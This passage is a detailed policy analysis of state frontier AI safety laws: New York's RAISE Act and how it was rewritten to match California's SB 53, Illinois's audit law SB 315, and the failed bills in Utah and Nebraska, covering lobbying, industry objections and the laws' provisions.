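Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, was showing AI companies a draft of his frontier AI bill by about October 2024, within weeks of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and had worked at the data company Palantir and several start-ups. A year later, he said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that the bill was needed because AI companies were skipping proper checks and releasing models without publishing safety information, despite the safety promises they had made to the White House in 2023.

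### A draft that answered the objections to SB 1047

Bores left out much of what had caused trouble in California. According to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article about the unpublished draft, he dropped the new regulator, the public computing cluster, and the shutdown requirement that had worried open-source developers. This left little in the bill for Economic Security California Action, whose main interest in SB 1047 had been the cluster.

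The draft kept safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protection. The attorney general could fine a developer and, if necessary, ask a court to halt unsafe development.

Much of the remaining text closely resembled SB 1047. The draft had the same computation and cost thresholds and the same aim of preventing "critical harm", and the bill later included the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had helped write the California bill, so some of their work reached New York whether or not their staff advised Bores.

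Bores sent the companies a second draft in December 2024. He told Transformer that some responded with "very substantive engagement", while venture capital groups in California refused to propose changes and later paid to fight the bill. This is only his account; the main group he seems to have meant, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, did not answer Transformer's questions.

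The draft drew some of the same criticism as SB 1047. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, told MIT Technology Review that a bill limited to catastrophes overlooked harms such as worker surveillance and data centers' strain on power grids. Bores had other bills on present harms and said this one was about models more advanced than any that existed at the time. Hugging Face, which had opposed SB 1047, still wanted legislators to regulate particular uses of AI instead of models.

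### What the sponsors dropped before the vote

Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, as MultiState's *The RAISE Act* reported at the time. In a memo to other legislators, he wrote that AI labs should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents.

Legislators removed two of the four provisions before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). They cut the whistleblower section and the requirement to hire outside auditors, who would have reported to the attorney general every year. Governor Kathy Hochul later took much of the blame for weakening the bill, but legislators made these cuts before she had a formal say.

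Losing the whistleblower section mattered less than losing the audits, which no existing law could replace. Bores's office explained that state labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct. This is plausible, because New York's general whistleblower law protects workers, including contractors, who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, carried the companion bill, an identical text that lets both chambers work on a proposal at once. He had already passed a law on children's use of social media over industry opposition. Both chambers passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared the bill to a rule requiring seatbelts and airbags, and stressed that it covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing.

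### Which groups campaigned for the bill

The two legislators credited no advocacy group with drafting or advice in their press releases at passage and at signing, so the role of the California sponsors is hard to establish. Encode supported the bill publicly. Adam Billen, then its vice president of public policy, said in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that legislators had chosen to protect New Yorkers from AI harms "rather than waiting until they're already here". Encode also counts the law among its achievements, which suggests that it did more than issue statements, though not how much more. The Secure AI Project was working on SB 53 in the same months, and it is unclear whether it did anything in Albany.

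Much of the visible campaign came from groups that had spent years fighting social media companies. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, supported the bill throughout the 2025 session. It co-signed a coalition letter on November 17, and on December 12 it and ParentsTogether, a parents' advocacy group, organized a letter from more than 150 New York parents. Accountable Tech (2025), another critic of the large platforms, praised the bill's passage and noted the support of youth activists. According to Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025), two students argued in the Buffalo News that AI companies should face rules just as students do.

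These groups all drew the same lesson from social media. In Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), the parents wrote that companies had often known their products were hurting young people and had done nothing. This is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know. But the RAISE Act required disclosure only about risks of mass casualties or enormous damage, so it would not have revealed the harms these parents described. As with the actors who supported SB 1047, the coalition included people whose concerns fell outside the bill.

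The supporters also included labor groups, start-ups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, according to Transformer. The same article cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the legislation, but does not name the pollster or give the question. Like the sponsors' poll on SB 1047, this one probably overstates support.

### The campaign for a veto

The industry's campaign began before the legislature voted and continued for six months afterward. Its members raised different objections:

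- In a joint letter of May 2025, R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), several associations told legislators that the bill had clear costs and no proven benefit. They also asked why it exempted Empire AI, a state-backed research computing project, if advanced models were inherently dangerous.
- NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Hochul for a veto on June 17. Hedger (2025), in *NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, objected to a patchwork of state rules and to placing liability on developers. The group also argued in NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that compulsory disclosures raise free speech problems.
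- CCIA (2025) asked for a veto the same day. It said developers would answer for what third parties did with their models.
- The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, predicted that developers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them.
- The Chamber of Progress, which had fought SB 1047, told Hochul the bill lacked a clear rationale and any sign of urgency.

The American Innovators Network, the group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, tried to rally voters against the bill. It hired lobbying firms, one of which offered to recruit local supporters and organize petitions, and bought advertisements that gave people a form letter to send to the governor. Transformer estimated that the group spent at least $300,000 on opposing AI regulation in the state in 2025. On its campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, the group claimed the bill would hand the market to entrenched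 technology companies. But the bill imposed no duties on developers until they had spent $100 million on computing, so its direct costs would have fallen on those same companies and their best-funded rivals.

The complaint about third parties was stronger, but CCIA overstated it. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the passed bill counted harm by another person against the developer only if the developer's own conduct was a substantial factor, the harm was a foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. But a developer would have had to judge these questions before releasing an open model, and could not have taken the model back if it judged wrongly.

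The Empire AI objection was clever, but the exemption probably made little practical difference. The state's 2025 budget gave the project $90 million in capital grants, less than a private developer had to spend on computing alone to come under the bill.

### How the wait helped the governor

The New York legislature can pass a bill in June and hold it until December while negotiating with the governor. Once the bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. Hochul received the RAISE Act in December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

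During the wait, the sponsors argued that other governments had already shown such rules were workable. In August, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice, and the sponsors said in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025) that this made the objections to their bill absurd. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September, they said in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (New York State Senate, 2025) that the two states could create "a new, de facto national standard".

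That second argument probably hurt them. If the aim was one standard for both states, a governor could reasonably ask why New York should not copy the existing law. AI companies were also asking New York to copy it. If the legislature had sent Hochul the bill in June, she would have had no law to copy.

Hochul sent back her proposal on Tuesday, December 9. It replaced the entire RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, with minimal changes, according to two people who had read it and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." Another complained that a law meant as a floor for AI rules would "suddenly become the ceiling". One source saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill, because large developers already had to obey the same rules in California. New York's attorney general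 would gain the power to punish violations, but the public would learn almost nothing new.

Her proposal went further than the local industry had asked. Tech:NYC, which lobbies for the city's technology companies, had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, according to Lapowsky's sources.

One source suspected that a super PAC had frightened Governor Hochul. Leading the Future, whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running advertisements that week against Bores, who was running for Congress. Bores, however, had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that companies had already spent months pressing for California's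 wording, so the timing of the advertisements proves little.

Hochul explained the changes when she signed, writing that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection had some merit, since Gluck had found the RAISE Act less detailed than SB 53 about what a safety plan must contain, which could leave companies unsure how to comply. But it does not explain the rest of the rewrite, such as the cut in the fine from $10 million to $1 million.

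### How chapter amendments work

Besides signing a bill as it stands or vetoing it, the governor of New York can negotiate changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors, and sign the original once they agree. The legislature then passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment after the chapter number each new law receives, to make the agreed changes.

This procedure gives the governor great power late in the year. Her threat of a veto is credible, the deadline is close, and a vetoed bill has to start again in January. Her one risk is that she signs the stronger version first and must trust the legislature to pass the weaker one. Legislators seldom have reason to break the deal, since they will need her signature on other bills.

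Talks on the RAISE Act seemed to reach a stalemate in December, but Hochul, Bores and Gounardes settled in the last week. Insiders had thought an outright veto unlikely after California's law passed. Hochul was describing New York as a leader on AI, so she too had something to lose if the talks failed.

Governor Hochul signed the bill on Friday, December 19, 2025, one day before her deadline and about a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' release of that date, states that the bill became law "today". Some accounts give the date as December 20, which seems to come from articles published that day, such as Ha (2025), *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

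The chapter amendment took three more months to become law. The Senate passed it on January 28, 2026, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to FastDemocracy's *S 8828* (2026) and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so the stronger version seems to have been formally in force for about a week. The amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53 took effect.

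### What changed

The table compares Gluck's summary of the bill that passed in June 2025 with the text of the amendment in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Provision | Passed bill, June 2025 | Law after the March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue; smaller ones have lighter duties |
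| Smaller models that learn from a frontier model's outputs | Covers them if the computing cost over $5 million | Does not cover them |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Bans their release | No ban; large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe in detail how the developer handles the risk |
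| Harm that the law aims to prevent | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
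| Third-party audits | None | None |
| State office | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |

The most important loss was the release ban, which has no equivalent in SB 53. The ban gave the safety plan some force, because it was the only provision that required companies to act on the dangers they found, not just describe them accurately. Companies did have grounds to worry about it. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

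The revenue threshold lets some well-funded laboratories avoid the heavier duties. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised a lot of money but is not known to sell a product, and the old threshold could have covered it. Removing the old bill's clause on smaller models was an odd concession to an industry that often warns of Chinese competition, because the clause would have applied to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that reportedly trained its models on the outputs of larger ones.

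The sponsors' best-known success in the final talks was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, because Hochul had proposed 15 days. They also kept the rule that a developer must report once it has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened. But they lost much of the bill's broader definition of an incident. Under the bill as passed, theft of a model's weights, a serious failure of safety controls or a model acting on its own all counted if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's narrower definition, which generally requires a death or injury. New York will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but most of the events might already have been in the news.

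#### The new office

The final law is stricter than SB 53 in a way that Bores had not planned. He left a regulator out of his first draft, but the negotiations produced one. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT).

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. Private companies must list anyone who owns 5% or more. The developers share the office's costs, so its budget should depend less on yearly politics. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for companies of this size.

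The office can also write rules requiring more reports or publications, including follow-up information after an incident, if these would help safety and transparency. Such rules could restore some of the disclosure that the sponsors lost, but the office cannot restore the release ban or the higher fines. Phillips-Robins and Singer note a more basic problem, that neither state's law explains how officials should analyze the reports they receive. With its rulemaking power and its own income, the office is better placed than California's emergency agency to work that out, if it can hire people who understand the models.

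#### What New York gained by copying California

Some of California's text was stronger than what it replaced. The RAISE Act as passed applied only to large developers, while the amended law also requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report on each new model and to report incidents. But the penalty clause names only large developers, so it is unclear what happens to a smaller one that ignores these duties. The amended law also adds California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use and its incident reports from the public.

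### A win or a retreat?

The two sponsors called the result a victory. Bores said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Both claims were defensible in December 2025, when California's SB 53 was the only other frontier law. But exceeding SB 53 was a modest achievement for a bill whose supporters had promoted it as more ambitious from the start.

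On December 15, the Tech Oversight Project was publicizing calls for Hochul to sign the bill and "Not Water It Down". On December 20, it announced a victory over "Big Tech AI Bullying" and did not mention the rewrite (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Advocacy groups have good reasons to celebrate, since donors and volunteers want results and legislators want thanks, so the group's praise is weak evidence that the law achieved what its members had asked for.

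The harshest judgments came from Lapowsky's unnamed sources, who were discussing Hochul's opening proposal, not the final deal. Outside observers were less enthusiastic than the sponsors. Berman and Oberfield, writing in the New York Law Journal, said the amendments had "dampened considerably" the bill's reach, and their headline asked whether it went far enough. Phillips-Robins and Singer were more favorable. They thought the agreement between the two states mattered more than the differences, because it weakened the claim that states would burden developers with conflicting rules.

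Opponents were fairly satisfied. Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step". In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments but still complained of a patchwork of state laws. That complaint was weak, because the act copied most of its text from California's law.

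## Why did Illinois go further and require audits?

Illinois was the first state to enact an audit requirement for frontier AI developers. Earlier bills in other states, including SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 53, contained audit requirements at some stage, but none of those requirements became law.

### How SB 315 passed

The AI text of SB 315 went from first filing to final vote in sixteen days. The bill dated from January 2025, when it made only technical changes to a predatory-lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Illinois legislators often file placeholder bills and replace the text later, which saves time at the end of a session.

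Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the new text on May 11, 2026, and presented it in committee on May 13. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Pritzker signed it on July 6.

The law's text seems to combine two earlier bills. It has the same name, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and the same structure as Edly-Allen's own SB 3312, which followed the outline of California's law. Third-party audits were already in HB 4705, a bill by Representative Daniel Didech that combined duties for frontier developers with child-protection duties for chatbot companies, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Didech then carried SB 315 in the House.

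### The rival bill on liability

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. Senator Bill Cunningham, also a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and it could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

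OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which has the same title as Didech's bill and would have made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child.

Legal scholars criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter legally when it does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get almost complete protection in return for a very weak requirement.

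SB 3444 had no obvious influence on the text of SB 315. The law does not let private citizens sue over violations, but neither do California's and New York's. It also preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so someone harmed by a model can still sue for negligence. SB 3444 may have mattered politically, because it left OpenAI in a position that was hard to defend, and SB 315 gave the company a safety bill it could support. Cunningham joined SB 315 as a chief co-sponsor on the day the House passed it. It is unknown whether he or OpenAI gave up SB 3444 in exchange.

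### What the law requires

The statute settles several points on which press accounts differ. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the property damage in its definition of catastrophic risk at more than $1 billion. A news story that WTOP carried gives $1 million, which must be a slip. The same story says the law takes effect in 2028, but its duties begin in stages:

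- **January 1, 2027:** The law takes effect. Developers must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state, list their main owners, and share the cost of administering the law.
- **January 1, 2028:** Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and start hiring auditors every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.
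- **January 1, 2029:** The Illinois Emergency Management Agency owes legislators and the governor its first yearly report on incidents, with any changes it recommends to the law.

The later date for frameworks makes little practical difference because California already requires them. The computation and revenue thresholds are the same as in the other two states.

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have expertise in frontier model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may ban copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

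The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the emergency agency are entitled only to the redacted version, which limits how well they can check the auditor's work.

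The audits address one of Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaints about SB 53, that nobody checks whether companies keep their promises. A bad audit could also lead to a fine, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, with the same maximums as in New York. But the law still sets no minimum standard for the framework. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could do everything in its plan, have the evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky.

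### What the Secure AI Project and Encode did

The Secure AI Project was the most visible advocacy group behind the bill. Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. This evidence was effective because it came from companies the bill would regulate. His claim that model capabilities double every four months was less rigorous, because such estimates usually measure the length of tasks a model can complete, not how dangerous it is.

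According to Shaw Local, the group's requests and recommendations also shaped the May amendments, along with those of Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the emergency agency. The amendments specified who may conduct an audit and what it must include, protected companies' confidential information, and moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. The group may also have contributed to Didech's earlier bill, which uses the same phrase, "public safety and child protection", as the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, though that does not prove who wrote it.

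Encode's role is less clear, but it was probably a supporting one at most. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, cites the Illinois audits as progress for the movement, but press accounts of the campaign mention the Secure AI Project and not Encode.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

OpenAI emphasized the value of a common standard. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could set a "de facto national direction of travel" with matching laws. The company later called this approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. On the day the House voted, OpenAI published a voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements.

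Anthropic put more weight on enforcement. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quoted Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, as saying that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models grow more powerful. Anthropic representatives attended the signing.

The law also cost both companies little. They already published safety plans and had to comply with SB 53, so the main new burden was the audit, a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The auditor also tests a company only against its own framework. Three other large developers, Google, xAI and Meta, did not respond when Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) asked for comment.

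### The objections to audits

The trade group TechNet argued that the state would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certification. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, made a similar point at the first hearing, saying nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. The amendments seem to have satisfied Curran, who later became a chief co-sponsor, but not TechNet, which repeated its objection on May 20.

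TechNet had a point, because the law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and frontier AI is too new to have many. Didech replied that legislative staff had looked into the market and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work. A year earlier, California's Assembly committee had judged that the industry needed until 2030. California's planned standards for AI auditors could help, since the first steps are due a month before the Illinois audits begin.

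Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, told Shaw Local that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The objection was weak because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not need an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI. That may prove true, but a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor.

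His worry about start-ups that adapt other companies' models was better founded. The definition of a frontier model counts the computation used in the original training and in any later changes, so a small company that modifies a very large open model might be covered by the law. It would then have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents. But the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers, so the risk to a start-up is small.

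### Did SB 1047 have to fail?

According to Qureshi, Revanur claims that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. Revanur also claims that each state's law makes the next one easier to pass, and allows it to be stronger, because governments feel more comfortable following a precedent. Her example is that California did not pass an audit requirement but Illinois did.

There is good evidence that the failure of SB 1047 helped. Newsom announced his expert group on the day of the veto, and a year later he signed a bill based largely on the group's report. But the audits are evidence against the much stronger claim that SB 1047 had to fail. A late draft of the bill would have required them two years earlier than Illinois does. If Newsom had signed it, California might have had audits, a shutdown requirement and new liability in 2026, unless the courts or later legislators had weakened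 the law.

The text of SB 315 supports the second claim. Legislators took the safety framework and the confidential summaries of internal-use risks from California's SB 53, and the 72-hour deadline and the registration of developers from New York's law. Illinois requires developers to renew their registration every year, while New York requires it every two years. SB 53 lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but Illinois accepts such a rule only if it also requires comparable audits.

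California's SB 53 weakened New York's later law by giving Governor Hochul a ready-made text to replace most of the RAISE Act. The governors may explain why Illinois went further. Newsom and Hochul signed only after their states' bills had become much weaker, but Pritzker said on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing SB 315, which his emergency agency had already helped to amend.

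#### Other explanations

An alternative explanation is that AI models had become more powerful. Didech cited Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had judged too dangerous to release to the public, and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. He also mentioned an "AI-inspired" mass shooting, though the law would cover few such events because its threshold is more than 50 casualties. New capabilities probably made the vote more lopsided, but they don't explain why Illinois acted when other states did not. Legislators in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee knew about the same models, and their frontier bills failed that spring.

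Another possible explanation is that companies wanted a single standard. Lawmakers estimated that the three states had about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national rule in practice. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that Illinois closely followed the other two laws' definitions and thresholds. But the wish for one standard explains these shared parts better than it explains the audits, which made the three laws less alike. Kudon complained about this difference, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the result as part of an "emerging patchwork".

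The law may also have passed because its requirements are modest. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Shaw Local that lawmakers had built on what they thought was politically achievable. He welcomed the bill but worried that its low requirements could become the long-term norm. Those low requirements help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic accepted audits, but not why a similar audit requirement failed in California the year before.

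The biggest change between the two votes was that California and New York enacted all the bill's other important provisions. Audits became the main point of dispute, and OpenAI, which had taken no position on SB 53, testified in favor. This fits Revanur's second claim fairly well, but it is only one case, and a willing governor may have mattered as much as the precedents.

California may soon provide another example. Wisor said in July that the next step was for outsiders to evaluate the models' risks and judge when they are ready for release, and the plan that Newsom's experts published in November moves in that direction. If the plan became law, it would support Revanur's argument, although OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after the Illinois law but before the plan, gave Newsom a separate reason to act.

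Massachusetts legislators have also introduced a frontier AI bill. They can now copy Illinois's law, which requires audits, or one of the two state laws that don't. The large developers supported audits in Illinois, so they will find it harder to argue in Massachusetts that audits are unworkable.

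## How have the groups fared in Republican-led states?

Encode and the Secure AI Project backed frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee in early 2026. Republican legislators introduced all three, the White House pressed them to weaken or drop the bills, and none became law. Legislators in these states were more willing to regulate chatbots that talk to children. By April, the bills in Nebraska and the Tennessee Senate retained only their chatbot rules.

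### How the groups ran the campaigns

According to the Washington Examiner, which cites public records, both groups registered lobbyists in each state before a legislator introduced the bill. In Nebraska they did so within days of each other in early January and hired the same firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady. They also seem to have shared a firm in Tennessee. In Utah they registered in the months before the bill appeared.

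Legislative records confirm that Senator Tanya Storer introduced Nebraska's LB 1083 on January 15 (LegiScan, *NE LB1083*, 2026) and that Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 had its first reading in Utah on January 20. The Examiner's article is the only source here for the lobbyists' registration dates and the groups' spending.

The timing is less suspicious than the article suggests. Nebraska senators may introduce bills only in the first ten legislative days of a session, which begins in early January, so a group with a bill there would need a lobbyist by then whether the idea was its own or the senator's. Sharing a firm does show that the groups coordinated, but they did so openly in Utah, where staff of both praised Fiefia's bill in the same press release.

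The groups also tried to show that voters were on their side. Encode commissioned a poll in Utah and used the results in mass text messages urging voters to press their representatives. In Tennessee, the two groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted another commissioned poll. Local names are common in lobbying, but this one makes it harder for voters to see that the organizers are in Washington and San Francisco.

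The Utah poll found 90% support. In Tennessee, a February survey of 503 likely voters by Anchor Research found 88%, according to the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*. Published summaries in both states describe the proposal as requiring developers to "implement safety and security protocols to manage critical risks and protect children". Voters who cared only about children would support that, as would voters who cared only about biological weapons. The Utah press release claimed that 90% of voters supported "the bill", although the finding it reported was about the general idea.

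A national Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 is probably a better guide to Republican opinion. The Associated Press reported that about six in ten Republicans in the poll wanted more government involvement in AI, compared with nine in ten Democrats.

### Two kinds of duty in one bill

All three bills combined rules for frontier models with rules to protect children from chatbots, which California, New York and Illinois left out of their frontier laws. Utah's bill would have required a large frontier developer to publish a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. The plan would have explained how the company reduced the risk of its chatbot causing a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Nebraska's bill put similar duties on any chatbot provider with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States,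 whether or not it built frontier models.

Storer said in the Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (2026) that she combined the measures to cover both the most widely used chatbots and the most advanced AI systems. The combination also brought in allies who might not have supported a bill on catastrophic risk alone, such as the Nebraska Family Alliance, which testified for LB 1083. But opponents could keep the popular half of a bill and remove the rest.

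The frontier half of the Utah and Nebraska bills was stronger in places than California's SB 53. Utah's bill would have made theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody was hurt, and protected employees of frontier developers generally, not just those who handle safety risks. Nebraska's would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. Senator Wiener had given up all three provisions in September 2025. It is unclear who put them into the two bills, but the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, had good reason to want them back.

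### Utah

Fiefia used to work at Google, first in sales and then managing a team that helped companies use an early AI model. He told AP that he had concluded the industry cared about money and "not doing right for the human race". When he introduced HB 286, he was preparing to run for the state Senate, and he made AI regulation a central issue in that campaign.

In January, days before Fiefia introduced the bill, Encode gave $10,000 to his campaign account, the Examiner reports. State law may explain the timing. Utah bars donations to legislators during the yearly session, which opened on January 20, so anyone who wanted to give that month had to do it before then. Fiefia's background also makes it unlikely that the money gave him his interest in the subject. Still, critics can cite the donation as a strong example of an advocacy group giving money to a candidate just before he carried a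 bill it wanted. Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, did not address the donation in his reply to the Examiner.

The bill started well and then stopped:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 20 | The House gave HB 286 its first reading |
| January 27 | A House committee recommended an amended version 8–0, with two members not voting |
| February 5 | The House reached the bill on its calendar and "circled" it, meaning that it put the bill on hold |
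| February 12 | The White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader opposing the bill |
| March 3 | More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked President Trump to ease the pressure |
| March 6 | The House filed the bill among those it had not passed |

The White House letter, which Axios obtained in February, called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (*Scoop*, 2026). The letter gave no legal reason. A source told Axios that officials had privately urged Fiefia for two weeks not to proceed and had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. The pressure followed from Trump's December executive order against state AI laws.

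According to the Utah Legislature's record of actions, the House put the bill on hold a week before the date on the letter, not after it, as Utah Public Radio reported. The letter therefore cannot have caused the hold, but the private conversations might have, because they began around the start of February.

The House could still have voted on the held bill at any time before the session ended. The law firm Mintz (2026) reported on February 27 that the bill was waiting for a floor vote and that Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, thought regulation should be left to the states. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group, blamed the White House memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Other supporters paid for billboards attacking David Sacks, then Trump's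 adviser on AI.

The bill never reached the state Senate, although PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) reports that it died there. The mistake probably arose because the White House had addressed its letter to a senator, Kirk Cullimore.

In the same session, a separate bill on companion chatbots, which simulate relationships with their users, had already passed the House and was on its way to the Senate, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026). So the House was willing to regulate AI that year, and the White House's opposition is the most likely reason it treated Fiefia's bill, HB 286, differently.

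### Nebraska

On February 9, the Nebraska committee that heard Storer's LB 1083 also heard a narrower rival, Senator Eliot Bostar's chatbot bill, LB 1185. It required chatbots to disclose that they were not human, restricted sexual content for minors, and made companies refer suicidal users to crisis services. Representatives of Google and two business groups, Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber, testified for it, according to the hearing transcript (Nebraska Legislature, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee*, 2026).

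The business groups said they were comfortable with the bill because only the attorney general could enforce it and the company that built a model would not automatically be liable for what others did with it. Bostar said his office had written an amendment with industry and others. Nobody testified against either bill, so the hearing gave little warning of what would happen to Storer's.

Storer made LB 1083 her priority bill on February 19, which improved its chances of a debate. But on March 24 the committee advanced it with an amendment that replaced the bill's text with that of Senator Dave Murman's LB 939. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026), Murman's bill would have banned minors from using chatbots with humanlike features, required strict age checks, and let parents sue. It was tougher on chatbot companies than Storer's version but did not address frontier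 models.

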